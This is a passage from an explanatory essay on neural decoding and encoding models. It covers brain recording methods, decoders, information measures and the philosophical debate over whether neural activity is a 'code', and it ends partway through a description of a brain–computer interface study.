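# Decoding what neural activity encodes, in brains and in trained networks

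## Neural activity, encoding models and decoders

Neural decoding uses recordings of brain activity to estimate what a person or animal sees, hears or intends to do. The activity "encodes" these things in the sense that it differs depending on whether a line on a screen is upright or tilted, or which word a person is about to say. An encoded property, such as the line's tilt or the word, is called a *feature*. Nobody designed the mapping from features to activity and no codebook for it exists, so researchers infer it from examples. They also disagree about whether "code" is the right word for this mapping.

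In an early example from 1926, Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman hung weights from a muscle and counted the electrical pulses, called spikes, in its sensory nerves. Heavier weights produced more spikes. A spike lasts about a millisecond and looks much the same whatever caused it, so a single spike carries little information about its cause. But anyone with Adrian and Zotterman's data could have estimated an unknown weight from the number of spikes. This would have been a *decoder*, a procedure that estimates the feature from the activity. Modern decoders use many more numbers, which depend heavily on the recording instrument.

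### What the instruments measure

A microelectrode is a fine probe inserted into brain tissue to measure voltage just outside the cells. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, separates this voltage into individual spikes from cells next to the tip, blended spikes from small populations within 100 to 300 micrometres, and slower fluctuations. The slower fluctuations reflect activity around synapses, the junctions where neurons receive their input, from as far as 0.5 to 3 millimetres away. No other common method gives this much detail in both space and time, but inserting an electrode requires surgery, and each one records from only a tiny part of the brain.

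Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires no surgery. It tracks blood oxygen levels, which change when nearby neurons become more active, and gives a reading for each of many small blocks of tissue called voxels. In ordinary studies a voxel is several millimetres wide and can contain a million or so brain cells, according to an estimate in Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* The blood responds slowly, and the signal peaks roughly 4 to 5 seconds after the stimulus, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, so the responses to two events half a second apart overlap almost completely.

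Most studies of the separate layers of the human cortex use voxels of about 0.8 millimetres. In *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026) used a 10.5-tesla magnet to achieve smaller voxels of 0.35 millimetres, each containing fewer than about 2,000 neurons in grey matter. While volunteers watched flashing checkerboards, activity in the primary visual cortex peaked in the middle layer, as expected for signals arriving from the eyes. The peak did not appear when the team scanned one of the same volunteers at 7 tesla with 0.8-millimetre voxels.

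Even in a small voxel, fMRI measures blood, and Logothetis argues that better scanners will not remove the ambiguity this creates. In experiments that combined fMRI with electrodes in monkeys, the blood signal sometimes stayed at full strength when neurons were not spiking, because their synapses were still active. The signal may also fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. An active voxel is therefore weaker evidence of what its neurons are sending onward than it appears to be on a coloured fMRI map.

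Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records, from outside the head, the weak magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce. Both track activity from one millisecond to the next, while fMRI is limited to a timescale of seconds because blood flow responds slowly, as the review *Magnetoencephalography* explains. Neither EEG nor MEG locates activity well, because each sensor picks up the summed activity of many neurons, the skull blurs the voltages before they reach the scalp, and different arrangements of sources inside the head can produce the same readings outside it.

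### From a recording to a point in space

All these instruments ultimately produce a list of numbers, called an *activity pattern*. Suppose an experimenter records two neurons for half a second after a picture appears, and counts 12 spikes from one and 30 from the other. The pair (12, 30) is a point on a graph with one axis per neuron. A third neuron adds a third dimension, and 200 neurons give a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same formulas for distances and angles still apply. An fMRI recording from a region of 500 voxels likewise gives a point in 500 dimensions.

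The experimenter chooses what goes into the list, and that choice can discard information. Six spikes give the same count whether they come in two bunches of three or in three pairs, so the count leaves out any difference in timing, even one that matters to the brain. An experimenter who suspects that timing matters can cut the half-second into short slices and give each slice its own axis, but this adds many dimensions.

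The same photograph never produces quite the same pattern of neural activity twice. Fifty showings of one photograph give a cloud of fifty points, and fifty showings of another give a second cloud. The less the clouds overlap, the more reliably an observer can tell from a new point which photograph was shown.

### Encoding models, decoders and Bayes' rule

An *encoding model* predicts activity from the feature. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) uses s for the feature and r for the neural response. In this notation, an encoding model gives p(r|s), the probability of each activity pattern r when the feature has the value s. In the picture of clouds, it describes the position and shape of each stimulus's cloud. A decoder estimates the feature from the activity. A full decoder gives p(s|r), the probability of each possible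 feature value given the response r, but many decoders output only a single best estimate.

Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, describe a method that extracts many features from a natural stimulus and fits a separate encoding model to each voxel. If the model predicts the activity in some part of the brain, they write, one may conclude that some information in the features "is also encoded in the brain".

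Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns an encoding model into a decoder:

p(s|r) = p(r|s) × p(s) / p(r)

The term p(s) is the *prior*, the probability that the decoder assigns to each value of the feature before any activity is observed. The term p(r) is the overall probability of the activity pattern, and dividing by it makes the probabilities on the left add up to one. So a value gets a higher probability the more often it produces the observed pattern and the more likely it was beforehand.

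*Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude* measures, trial by trial, how precisely a region of the parietal cortex registered the size of a payoff. The paper first fits an encoding model that describes how each voxel responds to each magnitude, together with the noise that the voxels share. For each trial, it then calculates how well the observed pattern fits every possible magnitude. The resulting distribution is narrow when many voxels agree on a small range of magnitudes and wide when the responses are weak or inconsistent. The paper uses this width as its measure of precision, which a decoder that returned only its best estimate would not provide.

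### Building a linear decoder

Many decoders learn to map activity directly to a feature, without an encoding model. The most widely used kind is linear, and the running example in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) is a decoder that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs.

The experimenter starts with labelled trials. Suppose a volunteer in a scanner sees 70 pictures of cats and 70 of dogs. Each trial yields an activity pattern labelled "cat" or "dog". The experimenter sets aside 40 trials, 20 of each kind, for later.

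The other 100 trials are for training. The decoder multiplies each voxel's reading by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

If the score exceeds a threshold, the output is "cat", and otherwise it is "dog". Training adjusts the weights and the threshold so that the outputs match the labels on as many training trials as possible. With two voxels, the patterns whose score equals the threshold form a straight line across the graph paper, called the decision boundary, with "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other. With three voxels the boundary is a flat plane, and with 500 it is the equivalent of a plane in 500 dimensions. A flat boundary cannot separate clouds that curl around each other, so a linear decoder can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

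A decoder's weights are easy to misread. Suppose voxel 1 goes up by one unit for cats, but its reading also drifts with the volunteer's breathing. Voxel 2 shows only the drift. Subtracting voxel 2 from voxel 1 cancels the drift and leaves the cat signal, so training gives voxel 2 a large negative weight, even though voxel 2 alone would be useless for telling cats from dogs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a case like this to warn against treating a map of weights as a map of where the information is.

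A decoder with 500 weights can almost always fit 100 training trials perfectly, even if the experimenter assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Statisticians call this overfitting. Accuracy on the training trials is therefore not evidence that the activity encodes the labels. To test the decoder, the experimenter freezes the weights, runs it on the 40 held-out trials, and counts the correct outputs.

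That count then needs to be compared with chance. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 20 of the 40 right on average, but it would get 25 or more right about 8% of the time, so a score of 25 is weak evidence that the decoder works. Coin tosses would get 30 or more right only about once in 900 attempts, so a decoder that gets 30 right has very probably picked up a real difference between the patterns. The chance level also depends on how often each kind of picture appears. If nine pictures in ten were dogs, a decoder that always answered "dog" would be right 90% of the time without using the brain activity at all.

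How much a good score means also depends on what the experimenter held out for testing. If the volunteer saw only one cat picture and one dog picture repeatedly, success on new showings of those pictures means only that the two images produce different patterns of activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that the patterns already differ in the retina, because the images differ in light and shade. Adding more pictures does not help if the same ones appear in training and testing. To support a claim about cats and dogs as categories, the test has to use animals absent from the training data.

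### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy is a convenient score but a crude one. Information theory offers a measure that does not depend on any particular decoder. It begins with entropy, the uncertainty about a variable:

H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ)

The sum runs over all values of s, and using base-2 logarithms gives the entropy in bits. Two equally likely stimuli give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If one of two stimuli occurs 99% of the time, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, because the stimulus is nearly certain.

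The conditional entropy H(s|r) is the uncertainty about the stimulus that remains, on average, once the neural response is known. *Mutual information* is the difference:

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

The mutual information between stimulus and response is zero when the two are statistically independent and positive otherwise. It also detects relationships that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses. For example, the firing of a neuron that responds to very dim and very bright lights but not to medium ones can have zero correlation with brightness and still carry plenty of information about it.

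In a simple example, a single neuron responds to two equally likely stimuli, A and B. It fires on 80% of A trials and 20% of B trials, and these two percentages are the whole encoding model. Over all trials the neuron fires half the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability of A after a spike is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.8. After silence, the probability of B is also 0.8. The best decoder therefore outputs "A" when the neuron fires and "B" when it does not, and it is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

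Before the recording, the uncertainty about the stimulus is 1 bit. Afterwards it is that of an 80/20 gamble. Writing H(0.2) for the entropy of such a gamble:

H(0.2) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

The neuron carries 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits. Being right four times in five therefore removes only a little more than a quarter of the uncertainty.

The two measures can differ even more if the neuron responds as before but A appears on only one trial in ten. B is then more likely than A even after a spike, because the 20% of B trials on which the neuron fires outnumber the A trials. The best decoder answers "B" every time and is right 90% of the time, the same as it would be without the neuron. The mutual information is still about 0.10 bits, since a spike raises the probability of A from 10% to about 31%. That change would be visible if the decoder reported probabilities, but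 it doesn't affect the number of correct answers.

Larger populations can be decoded more accurately, up to a point. Suppose A and B are again equally likely, and a decoder takes the majority vote of three 80/20 neurons whose errors are independent. Its accuracy rises to about 90%, and the three responses together carry about 0.59 bits. This is less than three times the 0.28 bits from one neuron, because the responses are partly redundant. If all three neurons made their errors on the same trials, the extra two would add no information.

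This calculation is rarely possible for real recordings because it requires the full probability distribution over patterns, and a few hundred trials are too few to estimate that in 500 dimensions. Researchers usually estimate the information from a decoder's performance on held-out trials instead. Pohl and colleagues note that this estimate is a lower bound, because a decoder that is too simple or trained on too little data will miss some of the information in the activity. A decoder's failure is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

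The same methods apply to artificial neural networks. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, and for any input each unit takes a numerical value, its activation. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. As with brain recordings, a researcher can label a set of inputs, fit weights to the activations and test on held-out inputs. A decoder fitted this way is called a *probe*. The recording problem largely disappears, since whoever runs the network can read every activation exactly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also describe encoding models that combine network and brain data, using the units of a network layer to predict the response of each measured neuron or voxel.

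The 80/20 neuron leaves open what "encodes" adds to "correlates with". Its 0.28 bits are calculated entirely from a table of how often spikes and stimuli occur together. Mutual information is symmetric, so the stimulus also carries 0.28 bits about the neuron, yet nobody would say that the stimulus encodes the neuron. The figure would be the same for a cell whose spikes had no effect on anything else in the brain. Dupré la Tour and colleagues treat successful prediction as enough to speak of encoding. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that a pattern *represents* something only if it also has the function of conveying the information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

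## What makes a correspondence a code

Many things that nobody calls codes have correspondences like the one between the 80/20 neuron and its stimuli. In a dry region, for example, the width of a tree's growth rings corresponds to past rainfall. A researcher could fit a decoder to the rings, test it on held-out years and calculate the mutual information in bits. The table below compares tree rings with two standard examples of codes and with the optic nerve, the bundle of fibres that carries spikes from the eye to the brain.

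| | Morse code | Genetic code | Tree rings | Optic nerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there rules? | Yes, a table of letters and signals | Yes, a table of codons and amino acids | Regular but noisy effects of weather on growth | Regular but noisy effects of light on spikes |
| Would other assignments work? | Yes, if both ends adopt them | Yes, with different adaptor molecules | No | Partly, if eye and brain change together |
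| What reads it? | A telegraph operator | The cell's protein-building machinery | Only researchers | Later stages of the visual system |
| Did anyone design it? | Yes | No | No | No |

The assignments in Morse code are arbitrary but not random. E is a single dot, and Q takes four symbols. *The transmission sense of information* (2008) points out that there are too few short signals for every letter to have one, and that Morse was solving a practical problem when he chose which letters should get them.

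The genetic code is similar in this respect. *The physical language of molecular codes* (2010) treats the 64 codons, which are three-letter stretches of DNA, as symbols whose meanings are 20 amino acids and a "stop" signal. Adaptor molecules match each codon to its amino acid, and a cell with different adaptors would match them differently. Yet the code that evolved is roughly one in a million, according to *The transmission sense of information*, because common errors in building a protein tend to swap one amino acid for a chemically similar one.

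*Molecular Codes in Biological and Non-Biological Reaction Networks* (2011) defines alternative assignments precisely. A network of chemical reactions can implement a molecular code if it can map one set of molecules onto another in at least two ways, depending on which other molecules are present. Tree rings would not count as a code under a similar test. Drought produces narrow rings because trees need water to grow, and no change to the molecules that link water to growth would give a healthy tree its widest rings in the driest years.

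The optic nerve is harder to classify. Chemistry limits how light can change the electrical currents in the eye, but much of the wiring could be different. Two fibres could each carry spikes from the other's patch of the retina, and the animal would see just as well if their connections in the brain were also swapped.

### A strict definition and a loose one

Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, quotes a strict definition of "code" from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who complains that his colleagues often misuse the word. Merker defines a code as a rule-governed correspondence between two domains in which "alternative assignments would work". His example is the genetic code, and tree rings do not qualify. The definition doesn't mention a designer or a reader, but it seems to imply a reader, because an assignment can only "work" for something that uses it.

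Merker denies that neurons have codes in this sense. In *Codes are for messages, not for neurons* (2019), he quotes his teacher Eugene Sachs, who held that every cell has the same code and that "location is the only basis for significance". A spike from the eye looks much like a spike from the ear, and it contributes to sight rather than hearing because of where it arrives. This is a good reason not to look for meaning in the spike itself, but a weaker reason to deny that there is any code, since two fibres could exchange roles and the new assignment would also work.

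*Neural Representation and the Cortical Code* (deCharms and Zador, 2000) defines a neural code more loosely, as "a system of rules and mechanisms by which a signal carries information". This definition doesn't require the correspondence to be arbitrary. Tree rings arguably qualify, if a ring counts as a signal, and so does almost any neuron whose firing varies with a stimulus.

deCharms and Zador are much stricter about the word "representation". Like Kriegeskorte and Douglas, they require a function as well as informational content: the signal must be able to affect thought or behaviour. They imagine two neurons in a visual area that responds to motion. Both respond identically to every stimulus, but one has no axon, the fibre through which a neuron sends its spikes onward. That neuron represents motion only for the experimenter, because nothing else receives its signal.

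The same neuron can also represent more or less at different times. In a sleeping animal, a neuron may respond to fine details of sound even though its spikes only trigger a startle at any loud noise. On this account, it then represents only the onset of a loud noise, however much an experimenter could decode from it. A neuron can also have a function without representing anything. A circuit might need a cell that fires steadily ten times a second to keep its activity synchronized, but that constant rhythm carries no information about the circuit's inputs or outputs.

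### Brette's argument

The most sustained attack on the word "code" comes from the neuroscientist Romain Brette. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. To call neural activity a code is to claim that it corresponds to some feature, that it represents the feature for the brain, and that it acts as a message in a causal chain from encoder to decoder.
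2. Experiments establish only the correspondence, and this depends on details of the experiment that the spikes do not carry.
3. The correspondence cannot amount to representation for the brain, because only the experimenter knows the stimulus values. The brain never observes them and so cannot learn from them what the spikes mean.
4. The brain does not have the causal structure of a chain. Neurons, body and surroundings all act on one another continuously.
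5. The coding metaphor is therefore not a valid basis for theories of how the brain works.

Brette denies that a decoder's success explains perception or behaviour. He does not dispute that decoders work, and a decoder in a medical device needs only the correspondence. The journal published the article with more than twenty commentaries. Most commentators accepted that neuroscientists often misuse the metaphor, but they disagreed about whether the misuse is avoidable.

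### What the experimenter adds to the correspondence

Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes for an upright line and 10 for a tilted one, and an experimenter concludes that its spike count encodes tilt. If a fainter upright line also produces 10 spikes, a count of 10 indicates a tilted line only when the line is bright. The experimenter knows the line is bright because they set the brightness, but the spike count does not include this information.

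One possible reply is that a population of neurons might carry the information about brightness that a single neuron's count does not. This weakens the objection for brightness, but a population also responds to things that the experimenter held constant. Brette cites evidence that tuning in the primary visual cortex changes with the animal's task, so a decoder trained during one task may be wrong during another.

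Heart cells produce electrical spikes, as neurons do, and fire faster when an animal runs faster. By the loose definition, their firing rate encodes running speed, but few physiologists would describe it that way. Suppose a runner's heart beats 70 times a minute at rest, 120 at a jog and 170 at a sprint. A decoder could estimate speed accurately from the heartbeat on held-out runs, but it would also output "jogging" for someone sitting still who had just had a fright.

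In their commentary, Simon Schultz and Giuseppe Gava agree that the description is objectionable. They define the neural code broadly as "the set of rules which neurons obey", and say that the heart example is not a "reasonable coding analysis" because it fails to identify the appropriate coding variables. Brette answers that the dispute is about what makes a coding analysis reasonable. Schultz and Gava also offer a narrower definition, in which codes are the rules that relate sensory events to neural activity, but Brette sees nothing in it that explains what is wrong with the heart example.

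Limiting the word "code" to neurons would exclude the heart arbitrarily, and it would still admit the neuron with no axon. Adding a causal requirement doesn't help much either, because the heartbeat has a large effect on running by supplying the muscles with oxygen. A runner on a steep hill moves slowly while the heart beats fast, but the muscles still get the right amount of blood because the heart rate suits their effort rather than the runner's speed. If the heart rate stands for anything in the body, it stands for effort. This suggests a way to complete Schultz and Gava's reply, which is to define the appropriate variable as the one that has to match the activity for the activity's effects to be useful. Finding that variable requires evidence about effects, which a decoder's accuracy does not provide.

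Brette also describes a correspondence that misled researchers for decades. The lateral superior olive, in the brainstem, receives signals from both ears. Its neurons fire at rates that vary steadily with the difference in loudness between the ears, and the standard view was that they encode this difference so that the animal can locate a sound. A few researchers noted that the same neurons also respond to differences in arrival time, to overall loudness and to the mix of frequencies. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that earlier experimenters had mistakenly recorded local cells and missed the cells that project to other areas, because those fire only briefly.

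Brette blames the idea of neural coding for making the standard view so persuasive. This seems only partly fair, since recording from the wrong cells would mislead researchers whatever their theory. But the local cells' firing did vary with the loudness difference, so decoding from them would never have exposed the mistake.

### The brain as receiver

The psychologist Randy Gallistel defends the idea that the brain receives information about the world, and he describes perception as "world-brain communication". In his example, an animal that navigates by the sun wants to fly on a compass course of 200 degrees while the sun is at 120 degrees, so it has to keep the sun 80 degrees to the left of its heading. Gallistel says that its brain must subtract the sun's direction from the desired course to get this angle, and concludes that the brain encodes the angles.

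Brette replies that the evidence concerns behaviour. The animal flies as if it had subtracted one angle from another, but this does not show that any neural activity stands for either angle or that any circuit performs the subtraction. He seems right. Gallistel's argument still supports the weaker claim that something in the animal has to change as the sun moves across the sky, or the animal would drift off course. It does not show what changes or in what form.

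Brette accepts the communication metaphor at the edge of the nervous system. Light has to become an electrical signal before an animal can respond to it, and it is reasonable to ask how noisy or redundant that signal is. He extends this to the optic nerve, which is a bottleneck that carries signals mostly in one direction. He thinks the metaphor becomes doubtful when the supposed message is a category such as "tree". If the mind constructs the category, then it was not already in the world for the eye to transmit.

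Lee de-Wit and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that neuroscientists too often ask what an experimenter can decode, and propose asking instead what "the brain might be able to decode from that activity". Brette objects that the brain does not literally decode anything. A telegraph operator turns dots and dashes back into the original letters. When the brain responds to a line, it produces more neural activity and perhaps a movement, but it does not turn spikes back into a line or into the line's tilt in degrees.

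This objection to the word "decode" is sound, but mathematicians already use the word in a way that avoids it. *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) treats a code as just a set of activity patterns, called codewords, one for each stimulus. A codeword corresponds roughly to the average response over many showings of the stimulus, and any single response is a noisy version of it. Decoding means estimating the codeword from the noisy response. Because the brain has access only to activity patterns, the paper uses the codeword in place of the stimulus and omits the final step of mapping the codeword back to the stimulus.

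De-Wit and colleagues' question can still be asked in similar terms, as a question about which differences between activity patterns change what later neurons do. Unlike an experimenter's decoder, those neurons have no labels or list of stimuli, and what they can extract depends on their own connections.

Brette has another reason to think that neural codes represent too little. Perception requires a grasp of relations, such as how a sound will change when the head turns, and a spike count has no internal structure that could express a relation. Sidney Lehky and Anne Sereno suggest looking at relations between population patterns instead. For example, the pattern for a cat might be closer to the pattern for a dog than to the one for a car. Brette answers that the patterns don't represent these relations, because only the observer notices the distances between them.

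The distances could still matter to the animal. A later neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs will respond similarly to patterns that lie close together, so what the animal has learned about dogs may carry over to cats without anything in the brain measuring the distance. The animal could therefore benefit from the relation without having the explicit model of relations that Brette thinks perception needs.

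### Chains and loops

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, focus on the causal part of the argument. Brette claimed that function belongs to the whole organism and not to its components. Barack and Jaegle respond that biologists assign functions to parts all the time. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even if these functions serve the goals of the whole animal. They see no reason to treat encoding differently.

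They also reject the choice between a chain and a loop, because links in which one element simply affects another can together form a loop. Calling one element's activity a code for something else describes how the two are related, and they consider it a category mistake to expect the brain's physical layout to match the layout of that description. They add that approximations built from simple links and separate time steps have been very successful, and cite artificial networks that generate speech, predict video and control robots.

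Brette answers with the example of three gears. Any two of them can mesh and turn, but if all three mesh with one another, none can move. Studying each pair in isolation would not reveal this. He also points out that neuroscientists rarely say that one neuron encodes another. They say that a neuron encodes something outside the brain, so coding claims usually describe different links from those in Barack and Jaegle's picture.

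The gears give some support to both sides. Gears that touch must turn in opposite directions. If the first turns clockwise, the second and third must both turn anticlockwise, which they cannot do while touching each other. So a rule about pairs explains why the system jams, but only together with a description of how the gears are arranged. Likewise, the finding that a neuron responds to tilt could become part of an explanation of behaviour once someone describes the circuit around the neuron.

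Interventions have a similar limit. Brette imagines an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Two people will have nowhere to park, however early everyone arrives. But people who arrive early find a space, and any one latecomer who starts arriving early will find one too, so both observation and intervention suggest that lateness causes the parking problem. The result is true for that latecomer but misleading about the car park as a whole. An experimenter who changes one neuron's firing and sees behaviour change could make the same mistake.

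The disagreement also affects which property of neural activity researchers should study. In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) had earlier criticized the long debate over whether neurons use a code based on firing rates or spike timing. Researchers usually asked which of the two varies with the stimulus. He argued that both may vary, and that the question that matters for the brain is which has a causal role. Barack and Jaegle disagree with his view that a rate cannot be a cause because it is an average, but say they lack the space to argue the point.

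### Bickhard's regress

In *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, Mirski and Bickhard (2019) argue that an encoding needs an interpreter who already knows what is at both ends of the correspondence and how the two are related. Their objection would apply even if the brain were a simple chain, and they direct it at any model of cognition that relies on encodings, whether or not it comes from neuroscience.

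A telegraph operator who hears a dot and a dash writes down the letter A. The operator must recognize the sound, know the letter and know that one stands for the other. Morse code is useful to people who have this knowledge, but the code doesn't explain how they came to know what a letter is. Suppose that 30 spikes encode "upright" and that a later brain area interprets them. If the area's knowledge of "upright" is itself an encoding, it needs another interpreter, and so on without end. If the knowledge is something else, that something else explains how the brain represents upright lines.

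The genetic code is a useful check on this argument. A ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, joins amino acids in the order set by a series of codons. Adaptor molecules match the codons to amino acids chemically, so the ribosome needs neither an understanding of the code nor a further reader. A code can therefore have a reader that doesn't understand the message, and the regress threatens only accounts that require the reader to understand it.

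Neural circuits can work without an interpreter too. Brette's example is the stretch reflex. Stretching a muscle makes a sensory neuron fire, which excites a motor neuron, and the muscle contracts and resists the stretch. Brette says that we can explain the reflex from the dynamics of this loop, without looking for a code for stretch or a neuron that performs a subtraction. The sensory spikes do carry information about the stretch, which is why the contraction suits it. Saying that the spikes "encode" the stretch, in this sense only, doesn't assume that anything in the spinal cord understands them.

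The regress causes the least trouble for the purely statistical use of "encode", because the interpreter is the experimenter, who knows both the stimulus and the neural activity. But used this way, the word adds little to "correlates with". The philosopher Justin Garson argues that Adrian could hardly have asked how spikes relate to a stimulus without thinking of them as a code. Brette replies that scientists study how air pressure relates to rain without mentioning codes.

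It is also still justified to say that the optic nerve encodes information, because the claim concerns how much a channel transmits, not how anyone interprets it. The claim that a state represents a feature because its effects depend on the information it carries is justified too, provided that the description of those effects does not assume a reader who already knows what the feature is. Birch and Smortchkova (2019) want neuroscientists to use explicit and demanding conditions of this sort. They say that loose talk of coding blurs the difference between representing a property and merely detecting it.

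The idea of a neural code fails when it is used as an explanation. Saying that a person sees a face because some neurons encode the face and the rest of the brain reads the code does not explain the reading, which is the part that needed explaining. Bickhard instead treats representation as anticipation, so that an internal process represents something by preparing the animal for what it could do next and what would follow. Brette favours an approach of this kind but admits that it raises more questions than it solves.

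Even where calling a correspondence a code is justified, it can be unclear how downstream neurons come to match the sensory neurons that signal to them. Many sensory neurons adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus stays the same, so a given spike count corresponds to different stimuli at different moments. An experimenter can correct for this using a record of the stimulus. Downstream neurons have no such record. For the animal to keep responding appropriately, they would have to adjust as the sensory neurons adapt, and they can detect that adaptation only through the spikes themselves.

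## How a code can arise without a designer

Telegraph operators share a code because they learn it from the same table. Neurons have no such table, so sender and receiver must come to use the same code some other way. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that two players can win reliably only if they share a code. Brian Skyrms later found in computer simulations that the players can arrive at one by trial and error, without any prior agreement.

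### A game with two signals

The smallest version of the game appears in *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues. A coin toss sets the state of the world to 1 or 2. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act matches the state, and both lose otherwise.

Each player chooses by drawing a ball from an urn. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls marked A and balls marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 and balls marked 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind, so both choices are equally likely at first. After a win, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. After a loss, each player only puts the ball back.

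One possible opening goes like this:

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | Sender's urn 1 | Sender's urn 2 | Chance of winning the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | Loss | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | 51% |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | Win | 1 A, 2 B | 2 A, 1 B | 56% |
| 4 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | 1 A, 2 B | 3 A, 1 B | 59% |

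Every win adds one ball on each side, so the contents of the sender's urns determine the contents of the receiver's. For example, the receiver's urn A always holds as many 2 balls as the sender's urn 2 holds A balls.

The win in round 1 is pure luck, but it makes the sender more likely to send A in state 2 and the receiver more likely to answer A with act 2. In round 2 the sender happens to send A in state 1, and the receiver's new habit makes them fail. In round 3 they succeed with B. After four rounds the signal carries about 0.13 bits of information about the state, compared with none at the start.

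If the sender had drawn B in round 1 and the receiver had still chosen act 2, the same rule would have pushed them towards the opposite code. Argiento and colleagues prove that the share of wins approaches 100% with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges half the time. Starting with unequal numbers of balls can make one code more likely.

The proof follows a quantity that measures which code is ahead. In terms of the sender's balls, it is

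Q = (A balls in urn 1 × B balls in urn 2) − (B balls in urn 1 × A balls in urn 2)

The paper uses proportions instead of counts, which gives Q the same sign. When Q is zero, the sender is equally likely to send A in either state, so the signal carries no information. In the table, Q goes from 0 to −1, then to −3 and −5. The players could in theory stay at zero, since neither can do better by changing alone while the other ignores the signal or sends it at random. But this balance is unstable, because once chance has moved Q away from zero, later rounds on average move it further in the same direction.

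### Why larger games can settle on a bad code

With three states, three signals and three acts, the same learning rule sometimes fails. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) describes how the players get stuck. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver guesses between acts 1 and 2 after signal 1, and chooses act 3 after either of the other signals. They always win in state 3 and win half the time in the other two states, so they win two rounds in three overall.

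The sender has a spare signal that could separate state 2 from state 1. But if the sender uses signal 2 for state 2, the receiver will still respond with act 3. The players will then lose every time in state 2, and their overall success rate will fall to one half. To do better, they must change together, and neither gains by changing first.

Barrett and Zollman simulated 1,000 games of each size, with a million rounds per game. The players ended up winning less than 80% of the time in 9.6% of games with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight, though even in those games they did better than chance. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) shows which imperfect codes can last in games of any size. A state can have several signals, and several states can share one signal, but a state with several signals cannot share any of them.

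The two-state game can also fail if one state is much more common than the other. If state 2 came up in nine rounds out of ten, a receiver who always chose act 2 would win 90% of the time without using the signal, and the urn rule doesn't penalize losses. Barrett and Zollman found that a penalty helps in larger games. When they added two balls after a win and removed one after a loss, the share of eight-state games in the highest band of success rose from 41% to 89%. Removing balls is a form of forgetting, and it stops early, partial successes from keeping a poor code in place.

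A neural code that arose through reinforcement could be inefficient in ways no engineer would choose. Researchers who assume the brain uses the best available code may look for the wrong one.

### Decoders in the connections

After a long game, the receiver almost always answers A with act 2, but this rule exists only as a surplus of act-2 balls in one urn. In the brain, the closest counterparts to the numbers of balls are the strengths of synapses, called synaptic weights. The larger the weight, the more a spike from one neuron affects the next.

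Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo has developed a detailed account of this idea. In the group's models, each neuron responds to a feature according to its own tuning, and a weighted sum of many neurons' activity gives an estimate of the feature. The weights are the decoder. Each synaptic weight combines how the sending neuron contributes to the estimate with how the receiving neuron responds to the estimated feature, so the brain contains no separate component that holds the decoder.

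In the simplest case, the synaptic weight is the sending neuron's decoding weight multiplied by the receiving neuron's sensitivity. A decoding weight of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 3 give a synaptic weight of 0.6, but so do a decoding weight of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 2. Someone who measured only the synapse could not tell which decoding weight it came from. Changing the synapse would change both the calculation and the tuning of the receiving neuron. Eliasmith's group concludes that neurons do not have to keep encoding and decoding separate, although the distinction helps researchers understand what neurons do.

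This does not explain how the weights acquire useful values. In the signalling game, both players find out immediately whether they won, while a synapse deep in the brain may get only weak or delayed feedback on how a movement turned out. Brain–computer interfaces make the problem easier to study because the experimenter builds the receiver.

### Learning to drive a fixed decoder

A brain–computer interface turns recorded activity into the movements of a device, such as a cursor on a screen. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, recorded from the motor cortex of two monkeys reaching for targets and fitted a linear decoder that estimated shoulder and elbow angles from the activity. Then they restrained the arm and let the decoder move the cursor. They kept the decoder's weights fixed and used the same neurons every day, 15 in one monkey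 and 10 in the other.

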